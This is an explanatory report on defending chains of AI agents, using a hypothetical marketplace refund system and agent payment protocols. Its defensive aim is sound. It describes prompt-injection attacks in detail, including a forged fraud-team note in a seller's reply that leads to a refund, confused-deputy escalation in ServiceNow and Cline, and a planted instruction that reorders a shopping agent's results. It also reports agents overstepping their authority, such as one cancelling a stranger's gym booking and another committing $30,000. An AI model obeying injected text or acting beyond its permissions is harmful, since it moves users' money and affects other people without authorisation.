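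The checker must be able to stop the action or send it back. Xie and colleagues tested a system that breaks messages into single claims, checks them and blocks false ones. Under attack, the system's strictest setting kept the final result clean in 94% of runs. When the system could not block messages, that fell to 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for no defence. The strictest setting used about 2.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per usable result as the fastest setting, which reached 89%. Having a model review its own output before sending it worked in 32% of runs.

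A check at the end also leaves more work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, an average of one round already contained the error. When they intervened at the sixth, 3.9 rounds did. These figures don't measure how likely a correction was to succeed, but they suggest placing one check directly after the investigation, before the decision model builds on its findings. Each added check needs testing for how many correct cases it gets wrong as well as how many errors it catches. A buyer can write instructions to the models in the original message, so the checker also needs protection from that message.

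### Different models

Using a different company's model as the checker is sensible but may do little to reduce shared errors. On the leaderboard with the 60% average, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. On the other leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8. Because knowing who made the models is a poor guide to how often they share errors, an operator should choose the pair by running both models on its own past cases and counting how often both are wrong on the same case.

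A checker that uses different evidence may help more than one from a different developer. If the first model relies on the seller's account of a delivery, the second could use the courier's record. Two models that read the same false tracking entry will probably make the same error, even if different developers built them.

### Fixed rules for amounts and identities

Code can catch some errors without a model's judgement, so it doesn't repeat the models' misreadings. The marketplace's code already blocks refunds above the order price. It can also confirm that the buyer requesting the refund placed the order, and subtract earlier refunds from the limit. Before a suspension, it can confirm that the account belongs to the seller on the order and not to another shop with a similar name.

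The code that approves refunds can act on bad data from an earlier model. If it takes the order price from the intake model's case record, it will approve a $380 refund whenever that model has misread $38 as $380. The code therefore needs to take the price from the order database.

### Testing the whole chain on known cases

The marketplace can replace its invented 98% with measurements. It takes a random sample of old complaints, has experienced staff decide what should have happened at each stage, and runs the complaints through the chain with the action programs disconnected. Comparing the models' answers with the staff's shows the error rate at each stage and how often the next model corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. The staff should work without seeing the models' answers, or they may copy the models' mistakes.

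Asking another model to find where a case went wrong is less dependable. In case studies from *Aegis* (2025), strong general-purpose models sometimes attributed an earlier agent's mistake to a later one, or found no error.

If the true error rate is 7.8%, a random sample of 500 complaints will usually give an estimate within about 2.4 percentage points of it, which is enough to tell a decent chain from a terrible one. But if only 1% of complaints end in suspension, the sample will contain about five suspensions, far too few to judge how well the chain handles them, and a suspension can cost a seller $600 a day. The marketplace needs a separate, larger sample of proposed suspensions, plus some complaints where the chain should have suspended a seller and didn't.

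## How an attacker can steer a chain, and how to limit each step's authority

A chain that handles honest complaints well can still fail on one written to deceive it. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. A direct injection comes from the person using the system, such as a buyer who writes instructions to the models in a complaint. An indirect injection is in material that an agent looks up while working, such as a listing or a courier's note.

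An attacker who steers a single model working alone can do only what that model's tools allow. In a chain, a model that can't make payments may pass the attacker's request to one that can, where it looks like a legitimate message from another model. A filter on incoming complaints won't catch the request at that point, because it comes from inside the system.

### From a seller's reply to a refund

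Suppose a fraudster opens a shop on the marketplace and buys a $200 lamp from it using a second account under another name. The fraudster then complains from the second account that the lamp arrived broken. Because the marketplace pays for refunds itself, the fraudster would get the $200 back and keep the proceeds of the sale.

1. The investigation model looks up the shop's reply to the complaint. Part of the reply imitates a note from the marketplace's fraud team and claims that staff have already approved a refund.
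2. The investigation model has no refund tool, so it can't pay anyone. But it writes in its findings that the fraud team approved the refund, and leaves out that the seller was the one who said so.
3. The decision model reads this as a finding by the marketplace's own investigator and chooses a refund.
4. The execution model requests a refund of $200. The code confirms that this doesn't exceed the order price, and the refund program accepts the `complaints-service` login and pays.

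Each model used only the tools it was allowed to use, and the refund looks ordinary in the log. The failure occurred in the second step, which passed on the claim without identifying who had made it.

The same passage could also end up in the seller notes, where it would influence later complaints about the shop. Jing and colleagues describe several attacks in which hostile text enters an agent's memory and takes effect after the original conversation ends.

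### The confused deputy

This weakness, called the confused deputy problem, is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the requester and is led to use it on the requester's behalf. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Hardy and apply it to chains of agents in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*.

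In the lamp case, the seller has no authority to issue a refund, but the execution model does because its job requires it. The seller's words reach the execution model as a decision, and it acts on them with its own authority. The refund program then confirms that `complaints-service` may issue refunds, but nothing checks where the decision came from.

Nobody stole a login, and the designers had granted every permission involved, so stronger passwords wouldn't have stopped the attack. The refund program needs a way to link the authority it receives to the specific request it is processing.

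### How often injection succeeds

Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that hostile prompts could copy themselves from one agent to the next, like a computer virus. Later researchers have measured how often different kinds of prompt injection work.

Paul and Nandy (2026) ran the broadest test here, in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a six-agent system that analyses company filings, with an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 different texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. All six agents were instructed to reject unauthorised requests, but four still exceeded their permitted scope in at least one type of attack.

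| Where the attack works | Instructions only | Tools also limited by role | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

The four defences are role-limited tools, signed messages, filters between agents, and monitoring for unusual traffic. Paul and Nandy report that 4.2% of attacks succeed overall with all four in place, but the rates in the table average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

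These figures are a poor guide to what a new system would face. The models date from 2024, and the researchers reported the highest rate among the three. They also rewrote failed texts to get past the agents' instructions, which raises the rates, but they didn't keep adapting the attacks to each defence. Paul and Nandy cite Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, in which attackers who adapted succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

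Safin and colleagues planted a forged approval in a document that one agent retrieved and summarised for a second agent, the validator, which had to approve each task. Both agents ran on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Across three runs of 60 tasks, the validator approved none of the 24 unsafe ones, but the forged approval also led it to reject between 49% and 59% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the set-up. An attacker could exploit this second effect. For example, a seller who wanted to block an honest buyer's refund could plant a clumsy forgery so that the decision model would reject the case.

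Repeating an injection also helps an attacker. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a small set of tests in which one injection against an agent that coordinates sub-agents failed in all five trials. When the testers repeated it up to 15 times per trial, it extracted sensitive information in three of five trials.

Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but a simple calculation also suggests that repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, 15 attempts have a 54% chance of producing at least one success. The marketplace should therefore limit how many complaints and replies one account can send about the same order.

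### Attacks on chains that save money

Some companies send each case to a cheap model first and pass only the hard ones to an expensive model. A separate component, often another small model, checks whether the cheap model's answer is good enough. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an attack on such systems that adds text to the input, with one part designed to mislead the cheap model and another to mislead the component that checks its answer.

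Sun and colleagues tested 12 models in 33 arrangements on nine datasets. Attacks with a single aim cut accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised the token cost by up to 148.9% and lengthened the running time by up to 108.9%. These maximums are a poor guide to a typical case. The study considered attackers who could inspect the small models and the judging component, as well as attackers who could only submit text and watch the results.

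If the marketplace used this design, a fraudster would want a doubtful refund to stay with the cheap model. Someone who only wanted to cause trouble could get every complaint sent to the stronger, more expensive one. Ordinary code can remove part of the risk by choosing the model based on the action and the amount. For example, it can send every proposed suspension to the stronger model, even when the cheap model seems confident.

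### Cases in real products

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Its Now Assist product lets AI agents find and recruit each other. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, tested it with a user account that could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He filed a ticket containing an injection. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied text from a confidential ticket into Costello's own.

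ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give administrator rights to a user.

By default, the product grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team and let them discover each other. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior" and not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow confirmed to him that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. His account describes a test, not an attack on a customer, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour.

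An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, did reach the outside world. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account by Grith of how an attacker filed a report on 28 January with an instruction hidden in its title. The attacker then exploited several other vulnerabilities and got a malicious package into an official Cline update. Grith compared the result to a confused deputy, because developers had given authority to Cline, and Cline passed it to an agent that they had never chosen. The injection opened the way, but it needed the other weaknesses to do its damage. (Later sections cover attacks on payment agents and the breach of Instagram's account recovery.)

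### Matching defences to weaknesses

Each of these defences assumes that an attacker will sometimes deceive a model, and limits what happens next.

| Weakness | Defence | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| An agent holds permissions that its task doesn't need | Narrower permission at every delegation | The investigation model can read records but can't call an action program |
| A program relies on an earlier approval | A fresh authorisation check before each consequential action | Code looks up the order and earlier refunds just before paying |
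| Hostile text reaches an agent that can act | Separation of agents that read outside text from agents that act | The decision model receives a form instead of the seller's reply |
| An agent can ignore a limit in its prompt | Limits enforced by the receiving system | The refund program rejects any amount above the limit |

### Narrower permission at every delegation

When one agent gives work to another, the second should receive only the permissions that the first holds and the task requires, so that permissions never grow along the chain. For the broken lamp, the marketplace's code could issue a permission to refund order 48213 once, up to $38, within the next ten minutes. If an attacker deceived the execution model, it couldn't use that permission to refund another order or suspend a seller.

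Agents that start other agents also need limits on their authority, or each new agent may inherit all of its parent's authority. *When Child Inherits* (2026) studies how an injection spreads through such systems and proposes a registry of the resources each role may access.

Deciding whose authority should count is harder. One strict rule would give an agent no more authority than the least trusted person whose text it has read. That would have stopped Costello's attack, because the ticket's author had no right to read the confidential ticket. But buyers and sellers can't issue refunds, so under this rule no complaint could lead to one. The marketplace needs an exception under which a buyer's complaint can lead to a refund on that buyer's own order and nothing else.

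In Paul and Nandy's tests, limiting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside that role. The limits did not change the 31% success rate for injections between agents, because a deceived agent can still misuse the tools it has.

The limits added no running time, but the researchers don't report how many legitimate tasks failed because a step lacked a permission. Narrow permissions can also hide evidence. If the investigation model could see only the current order, it wouldn't notice that the same buyer had reported nine broken lamps this month.

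### A fresh check before each action

Even a narrow permission may be out of date by the time an agent uses it. The hypothetical purchasing agent, for example, checked its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation. The system can check the permission again immediately before the action, but it has to use facts from the marketplace's databases, because the models' case record may already contain the attacker's claims.

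Safin and colleagues tested this with the same 60 tasks, on a chain whose last agent could change a database of emails. They replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals, to simulate an agent under an attacker's control. All the unsafe actions went through when there was no check, but none did when there was one, despite the forged approvals.

The check combined a signed, single-use token tied to the task with a policy listing which actions were allowed on which resources. In another run, the researchers gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two parts separately. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action. The token alone stopped none, because a signature shows who approved an action but not whether the action is allowed.

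This is a reason to be cautious about another of Paul and Nandy's results, that signed messages with a record of their origin cut injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message in the investigation model's name. But if the seller's reply has deceived that model, its misleading findings will still carry a valid signature. The record of origin helps only if the next step uses it to treat the seller's claim as coming from the seller rather than from the investigation model.

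In the forged-approval test by Safin and colleagues, the policy check blocked none of the 36 legitimate tasks. A real policy would probably do worse, because theirs agreed with the correct answer on all 60 tasks. In their other test, many legitimate tasks failed because the validator treated them as suspicious. Adding a model call that removed forged approvals before they reached the validator raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 50.9% to 92.6%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check still blocked them.

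### Separating agents that read from agents that act

Jing and colleagues describe a broader move towards systems that separate deciding from acting. In the marketplace, the investigation model could read the seller's reply and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as "delivered", "not delivered" or "unknown". The decision model would see only the form, which has no field for a note from the fraud team.

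An injection could still make the investigation model choose the wrong answer, but the attacker would be limited to the answers on the form and couldn't introduce a new instruction or a different order number.

But the final check against the buyer's original message still needs a model that reads outside text. That model should be able to hold an action, but not to start one, increase its amount or change who receives the money. A hostile message could then make the model miss a bad refund or hold a good one, but it couldn't create a new refund.

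AppOmni recommends dividing ServiceNow's agents into teams that can each do only one kind of task, and requiring a person to approve privileged tools before they run. It doesn't say how many tasks this would delay or prevent.

When agents must pass free text to each other, a filter can check it for instructions. The filters Paul and Nandy tested cut the success rate of injection through documents and tool results from 43% to 9.5%, and their classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If the marketplace filtered all three handoffs and the false alarms were independent, about 647 honest cases a day would trigger at least one false alarm. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 32 hours.

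### Limits in the receiving system

An agent can exceed its user's authority without any attacker. In August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his AI agent to book a popular gym class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* relays their account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and used Anthropic's Claude. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page dates the incident to 30 April and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

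The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test, which had moved Andrew up to third.

The booking software checked that members made bookings and joined waitlists only in their own names, but it didn't check whose places they cancelled. That made the software itself a confused deputy, since it could cancel anyone's place at the request of someone who had no right to do so. When Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, the agent couldn't, because the software correctly blocked it from joining the waitlist in someone else's name.

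Accounts differ on whether Andrew's request came first. According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the agent cancelled the other member's place before Andrew asked to move up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent acted after he asked. The order affects how much Andrew is to blame, but the missing check would have protected the other member in either case.

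In response, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advised people to review and approve what their agents do, and advised online services to use appropriate authentication. Authentication establishes who is asking, but the gym's system also needed authorisation, which checks whether that person may cancel this particular booking.

A technology journalist quoted by The Next Web now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user. That may restrain his own agent, but the gym can't rely on every member to do the same. A commentary in SC Media applies the point to brokers, whose order limits may exist only in the customer's app. An agent that sends orders directly to the broker's server would bypass them.

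The marketplace has to protect its public interfaces in the same way, because buyers' assistants may call them. Checking who owns an order before cancelling it should block almost no legitimate tasks, since buyers have no reason to cancel strangers' orders. But staff need a way to reverse a wrongful cancellation, or the checks will block the fix, as they did at the gym.

### A permitted action taken for a bad reason

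Even with all these defences, the fraudster can still try to get a refund on the $200 lamp. The order is real, the buyer's account placed it, the amount matches the price, and nobody has refunded it. The policy used by Safin and colleagues received only the proposed action and the resources it would affect, so a similar policy couldn't check whether the lamp had arrived broken.

The defences stop the fraudster from using someone else's order or asking for $2,000. The remaining attack is closer to ordinary refund fraud, which doesn't need an injection because the fraudster can lie about the lamp from the buyer's account. The marketplace can look for evidence that the fraudster doesn't control, such as the courier's record of the parcel's weight, or a bank account shared by the buyer and the shop. It can also cap each buyer at two such refunds a month. That would limit one false account to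 $400 a month, but someone with 100 accounts could still take $40,000, so the marketplace still needs its limit on total refunds per hour.

Limits like these do little to prevent a wrongful suspension, because the chain is allowed to suspend accounts and a rival can trigger a suspension with one convincing false complaint. A person reviewing the suspension can catch the lie only if they see the evidence and who supplied it. If they read only the investigation model's findings, the rival's claim will look like the marketplace's own conclusion, as the forged approval did to the decision model.

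## Letting agents authorise payments

The marketplace pays refunds with its own money and runs every program involved, so it can set the limits itself. But when a buyer's AI assistant orders a lamp, it spends the buyer's money, and the marketplace and the buyer's bank must decide whether to trust software that neither of them runs.

Online checkouts are designed for a person to click "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces that click with a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised a payment agent to buy or pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

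AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now describes two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one final purchase. Some accounts, including one by PayPal, use the names from an earlier version, which had a payment mandate, an intent mandate for what the user wants and a cart mandate for the final basket. The intent mandate is roughly an open checkout mandate, and the cart mandate is roughly a closed one.

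### One purchase with the buyer present

Suppose a buyer asks a shopping agent for a reading lamp, and the marketplace sells one for $38. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment details, and a payment processor collects the money for the marketplace. A screen called the "trusted surface" shows the buyer the purchase and collects approval. It must run on ordinary code, without a language model.

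1. The shopping agent compares lamps and fills a basket. The marketplace writes a checkout document with the item and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards the buyer can use, and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. The buyer sees the details and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates for the buyer.
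4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the marketplace. The marketplace checks the mandate against the basket and asks its processor to collect $38.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and signs a payment receipt. The marketplace signs a receipt for the order.

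Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the signed checkout document. If someone changed the price to $380 after the buyer approved it, the hash would no longer match. A thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it for a different basket either.

AP2's formal specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires these checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses an agent to communicate. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

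### When the buyer is absent

Now suppose the buyer wants the lamp as soon as it costs less than $30, which may happen at three in the morning. The buyer signs open mandates in advance, which can restrict the shops, the items, the card, the dates, the amount of each payment, the number of payments and the total. When the price falls to $29, the agent fills in closed mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. The marketplace and the payment companies receive the relevant open and closed mandates together and check that the purchase meets the buyer's conditions.

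| Document | Signer if the buyer is present | Signer if the buyer is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout document with the final price | Marketplace | Marketplace |
| Open checkout and payment mandates | Not used | Buyer |
| Closed checkout and payment mandates | Buyer | Shopping agent |
| Order receipt | Marketplace | Marketplace |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

In the documentation's sample purchase, the buyer lets the agent spend up to $200 on one pair of trainers, at one shop, within an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish. An agent waiting for a price drop could need weeks, which gives an attacker longer to mislead it. A merchant that can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions can refuse it and ask the buyer to approve it directly.

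Where the table says "buyer", the signer may be the company that provides the agent. In one of AP2's two arrangements, that company signs for the buyer with its own key, which the other parties accept because the company is on a trusted list. The signature then shows that the company vouches for the buyer's approval, and it would still be valid if the company's approval screen were faulty.

A company that controls the whole purchase may not need signed mandates. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Amazon's assistant Rufus can watch a product's price and buy the product when it reaches a price the customer has chosen. Amazon can look up that instruction in its own records. Signed mandates matter more when several companies have to rely on the same approval.

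The AP2 specification also doesn't yet cover longer chains, in which one shopping agent passes a mandate to another. If an orchestrator hands the lamp purchase to a sub-agent, the sub-agent has no agreed way under AP2 to prove that it holds only part of the orchestrator's authority.

### A planted product at the top of the list

The buyer's approval in step 3 comes after the agent has chosen the lamp. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker could interfere before the buyer approves. They built AP2's buyer-present process with a shopping agent, a merchant agent, a credentials agent and a payment-processing agent, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used synthetic data and ran each of three conditions ten times, starting every run with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

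With ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant shoe first, though one run showed a minor instability. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, and the agent did so in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is less certain that the hidden instruction caused the ranking. In one run, the agent's output included fragments of the instruction.

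In the third condition, the attacker was a user who tried to get other people's data. Like the other attack, this one did not break a signature. The system exposed another user's data in two of ten runs and partly attempted to do so in three more. In a typical failure, it accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking again.

Ten runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. An attack that works 70% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about 3% of the time, so the planted instruction may be less reliable than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of data exposure is about 3% to 56%. The researchers also tested only one model and one shopping task, using handwritten prompts and their own build of the system. They measured which shoe came first but not whether a real shopper would approve the purchase, which was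 required before any money moved.

The ranking attack is the more serious problem for AP2, because AP2 leaves the choice of product to the agent, which has to read descriptions written by sellers. The data exposure looks more like a fault in this build, which let a language model decide whose records to open. AP2's current version requires the credential provider to check, in code, that an agent may use a payment credential. Debi and colleagues similarly recommend checks on sensitive data that run outside the model, along with filters for hidden instructions.

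Open mandates may only move the ranking attack to an earlier stage. AP2 restricts items by product code, so the shopping agent has to turn a request such as "outdoor basketball shoes" into a list of codes before the buyer signs. A planted description could put the attacker's product on that list. If the mandate restricts only the shop and the price, the agent can buy anything in that shop below the limit. AP2 acknowledges that an injection may lead to poor purchases, and relies on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage.

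### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the buyer asked for the cheapest lamp with a metal shade. A planted instruction makes the agent choose a $38 plastic lamp over a $24 metal one. The trusted surface correctly shows the plastic lamp, the price and the card. The buyer never sees the metal lamp, assumes the agent followed the request, and approves. The marketplace and the trusted surface both sign, every hash matches, and the payment goes through.

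The signatures prove that the holders of certain keys signed these details and that nobody has changed them since. They don't prove that the buyer read the screen, that the description was true or that the agent compared the lamps fairly. A buyer who approves twenty such screens a week may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

If the buyer is absent, the agent's signature is even weaker evidence of what the buyer wanted, because an attacker may have deceived the agent. The remaining evidence is the open mandate, which is only as precise as its conditions. For example, a mandate for "any lamp under $40" covers both lamps.

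The trusted surface could make approval more meaningful by showing the buyer's original words beside the proposed purchase, along with the cheapest alternative that ordinary code finds in the same category. The buyer might then notice that the metal shade is missing.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that AP2's records can show what each party saw, but argues that they don't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. That is a little too harsh, because if the agent paid $45 under a $40 limit, the records would show that a company had accepted a payment it should have rejected. They would help much less with the plastic lamp, where every company did its job. Under AP2, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol doesn't specify how long to keep them, how to retrieve them or how to settle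 the dispute.

### Visa, Mastercard and payments between machines

The card networks' schemes focus more on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website. The shop checks the signature, so it can let that agent in while blocking other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of the customer's card number. Payments in both schemes are still card payments.

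In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a protocol for programs that pay other programs. A program requests something, such as a data file, from a server. The server replies with the web's "payment required" code (402), a price and a payment address. The program signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar), and repeats its request. Once the server confirms the payment, it sends the file.

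A basic x402 payment has no basket and no approval screen, so any program that can use the wallet's key can spend the money in it. AP2 can supply the missing permission. In one sample in its documentation, an agent makes a purchase while the buyer is absent. The mandates define what the agent may buy, and x402 moves the money.

A recognised agent can still order the wrong lamp, because none of these schemes can tell whether someone has deceived it.

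### What a spending limit caps

Since no scheme guarantees a good purchase, the user also needs a limit on losses from bad ones. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500 a day. If an attacker gains control of the agent and the user notices after seven days, the attacker can take at most $3,500. If an alert reaches the user after two days, the maximum loss is $1,000. Halving the time to notice reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the daily limit does.

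The calculation holds only if the payment system enforces the limit, since an agent can ignore one in its prompt. Even a limit in the payment system can fail to produce the $3,500 cap:

| Weak point | What can happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | Ten $500 requests arrive together and all pass, because the system checks the total before recording any of them | Reserve the money during the check |
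| Separate limits | Three agents with $500 each can spend $10,500 in a week | Set one limit for the account |
| Midnight reset | Seven days starting at noon touch eight calendar days, so the agent can spend $4,000 | Count the previous 24 hours |
| Refunds that restore the allowance | A dishonest seller refunds $500 on paper, and the agent can spend it again | Count refunds only after the money has arrived |

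AP2 can express the limit, though not as a single field. The buyer could allow one payment of up to $500 a day, seven times, with a total budget of $3,500. This wouldn't work for an agent that has to make several small payments a day. If the mandate instead allowed payments at any time within the $3,500, the agent could spend everything on the first day. To prevent that, the buyer could sign seven mandates in advance, each valid on a different day with its own $500 budget.

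Several payments can each look acceptable but together exceed a budget, so AP2 requires whoever checks the budget to keep a running total of approved amounts. The rule against using one mandate for several purchases at once is weaker. AP2 instructs the shopping agent not to sign overlapping purchases, and allows but does not require payment companies to reject them. Because AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, an operator should ask its payment provider whether it rejects overlapping purchases.

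The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program writes a $500 limit as 50000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $50,000. A test payment of $501 would reveal the mistake, because it would go through when it should be refused.

A $500 limit doesn't stop an attacker from taking $499 every day. Restricting the agent to named payees makes that harder, particularly for regular bills, which have few legitimate recipients.

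### Which payments can be reversed

The real loss also depends on whether anyone can get the money back.

| Payment method | Can the payer recover the money? | Who often bears the loss after a successful claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Often. The card issuer can reverse a payment for reasons such as fraud or goods that never arrived | The merchant or the issuer |
| Bank transfer | Sometimes. Once the money has arrived, recovery usually depends on the recipient, the recipient's bank or a legal right to a refund | One of the banks |
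| Cryptocurrency | Rarely. Nobody can normally reverse a confirmed transaction, so the recipient has to send the money back | The recipient, if anyone can find and compel them |

Direct debits are easier to undo than they appear in the table, because the payer's bank can often return one that the payer never authorised. As with a card payment, the recipient pulls the money from the payer's account, whereas in an ordinary transfer the payer sends it. AP2's first version supported pull payments such as cards, and its roadmap adds instant bank transfers and digital currencies. As agents begin to use those methods, their mistakes will become harder to reverse.

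A reversible payment can lead the marketplace to refund a buyer twice. If the buyer disputes the $38 lamp with the card issuer, the issuer may take the money back from the marketplace. If the buyer also complains to the marketplace, the four models may approve a refund, and the marketplace would then lose $76. The refund program should check for an open card dispute before it pays. It should also send refunds only to the original card, so that a deceived model can't send the money to someone else.

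When a payment can't be reversed, the operator can delay sending it. A 24-hour hold on the first payment to any new recipient gives the buyer time to see an alert and cancel. A hold doesn't suit an x402 payment of half a cent for a data file that a program needs immediately. For payments like that, the operator can keep little money in the agent's wallet. If the wallet holds $20 and nothing refills it automatically, an attacker can take at most $20.

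### A speaking slot at Davos

None of these controls helps if the agent agrees to a payment on its user's behalf but doesn't make it. CBS News, citing the New York Times, reports that Sebastian Heyneman, founder of a San Francisco start-up, told an AI agent to find him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS doesn't say that he paid.

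Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which supplied the agent, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. For example, "get me a slot" can conflict with "don't spend much". An agent can accept an offer by email without using a payment tool, so a $500 card limit might never apply. Anyone mapping a chain should treat the power to accept an offer as a power to spend money, and cap the amount the agent may agree to.

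Lee said agents can already shop for people, but his company doesn't recommend using them for it yet.

### US banks restrict outside agents

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, reported that major US banks were finding third-party agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had given the agents their own usernames and passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. Unnamed sources said some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from their users. Many banks couldn't tell whether a user had directed an agent's actions.

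Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank hadn't observed any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, so its block looks like a precaution. Two people familiar with the restrictions confirmed them to Reuters, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins, and that such access isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the password. The chief executive of Charles Schwab described the number of attempts the broker had blocked as relatively small.

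No confirmed report shows that a customer lost money. The evidence supports a real problem with access, but not a wave of thefts.

Most banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Citi offers this through approved providers. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account. That requirement would permit AP2's buyer-present process. It might also permit open mandates, if approval in advance counts as authorisation.

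The banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that an agent could keep moving idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, which would cost banks cheap deposits. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warns that customers may come to deal with an agent instead of their bank. But banks also have a good security reason to refuse shared passwords, which give an agent the customer's full access and hide who is acting. That reason is weaker for an agent with its own key and a signed $40 limit, and a bank that also refused such an agent would need to explain why.

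### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank login and asks it to pay a $50 electricity bill, and it sends $500 to the wrong company. The main US, EU and UK payment rules were written before such agents existed, so applying them takes some interpretation. How they apply depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment.

| Rules | Payments covered | An agent exceeds the authority it was given | A thief uses stolen details |
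|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Consumers' debit cards and electronic transfers | Probably the consumer's loss | Mostly the bank's loss, if the consumer reports it promptly |
| US Regulation Z | Credit cards | Probably the cardholder's loss | The issuer's loss above $50 |
| US UCC Article 4A | Mainly business transfers | Usually the business's loss | Often the business's loss, if the bank followed agreed security steps |
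| EU and UK payment services law | Most electronic payments | Depends on consent and the customer's care | Mostly the provider's loss, unless the customer was grossly negligent |

Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't "unauthorized" if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the authority given, with family members and co-workers as examples. If a court treated the agent, or the company behind it, the same way, the customer would lose the $500. A customer who stops trusting an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as switch the agent off.

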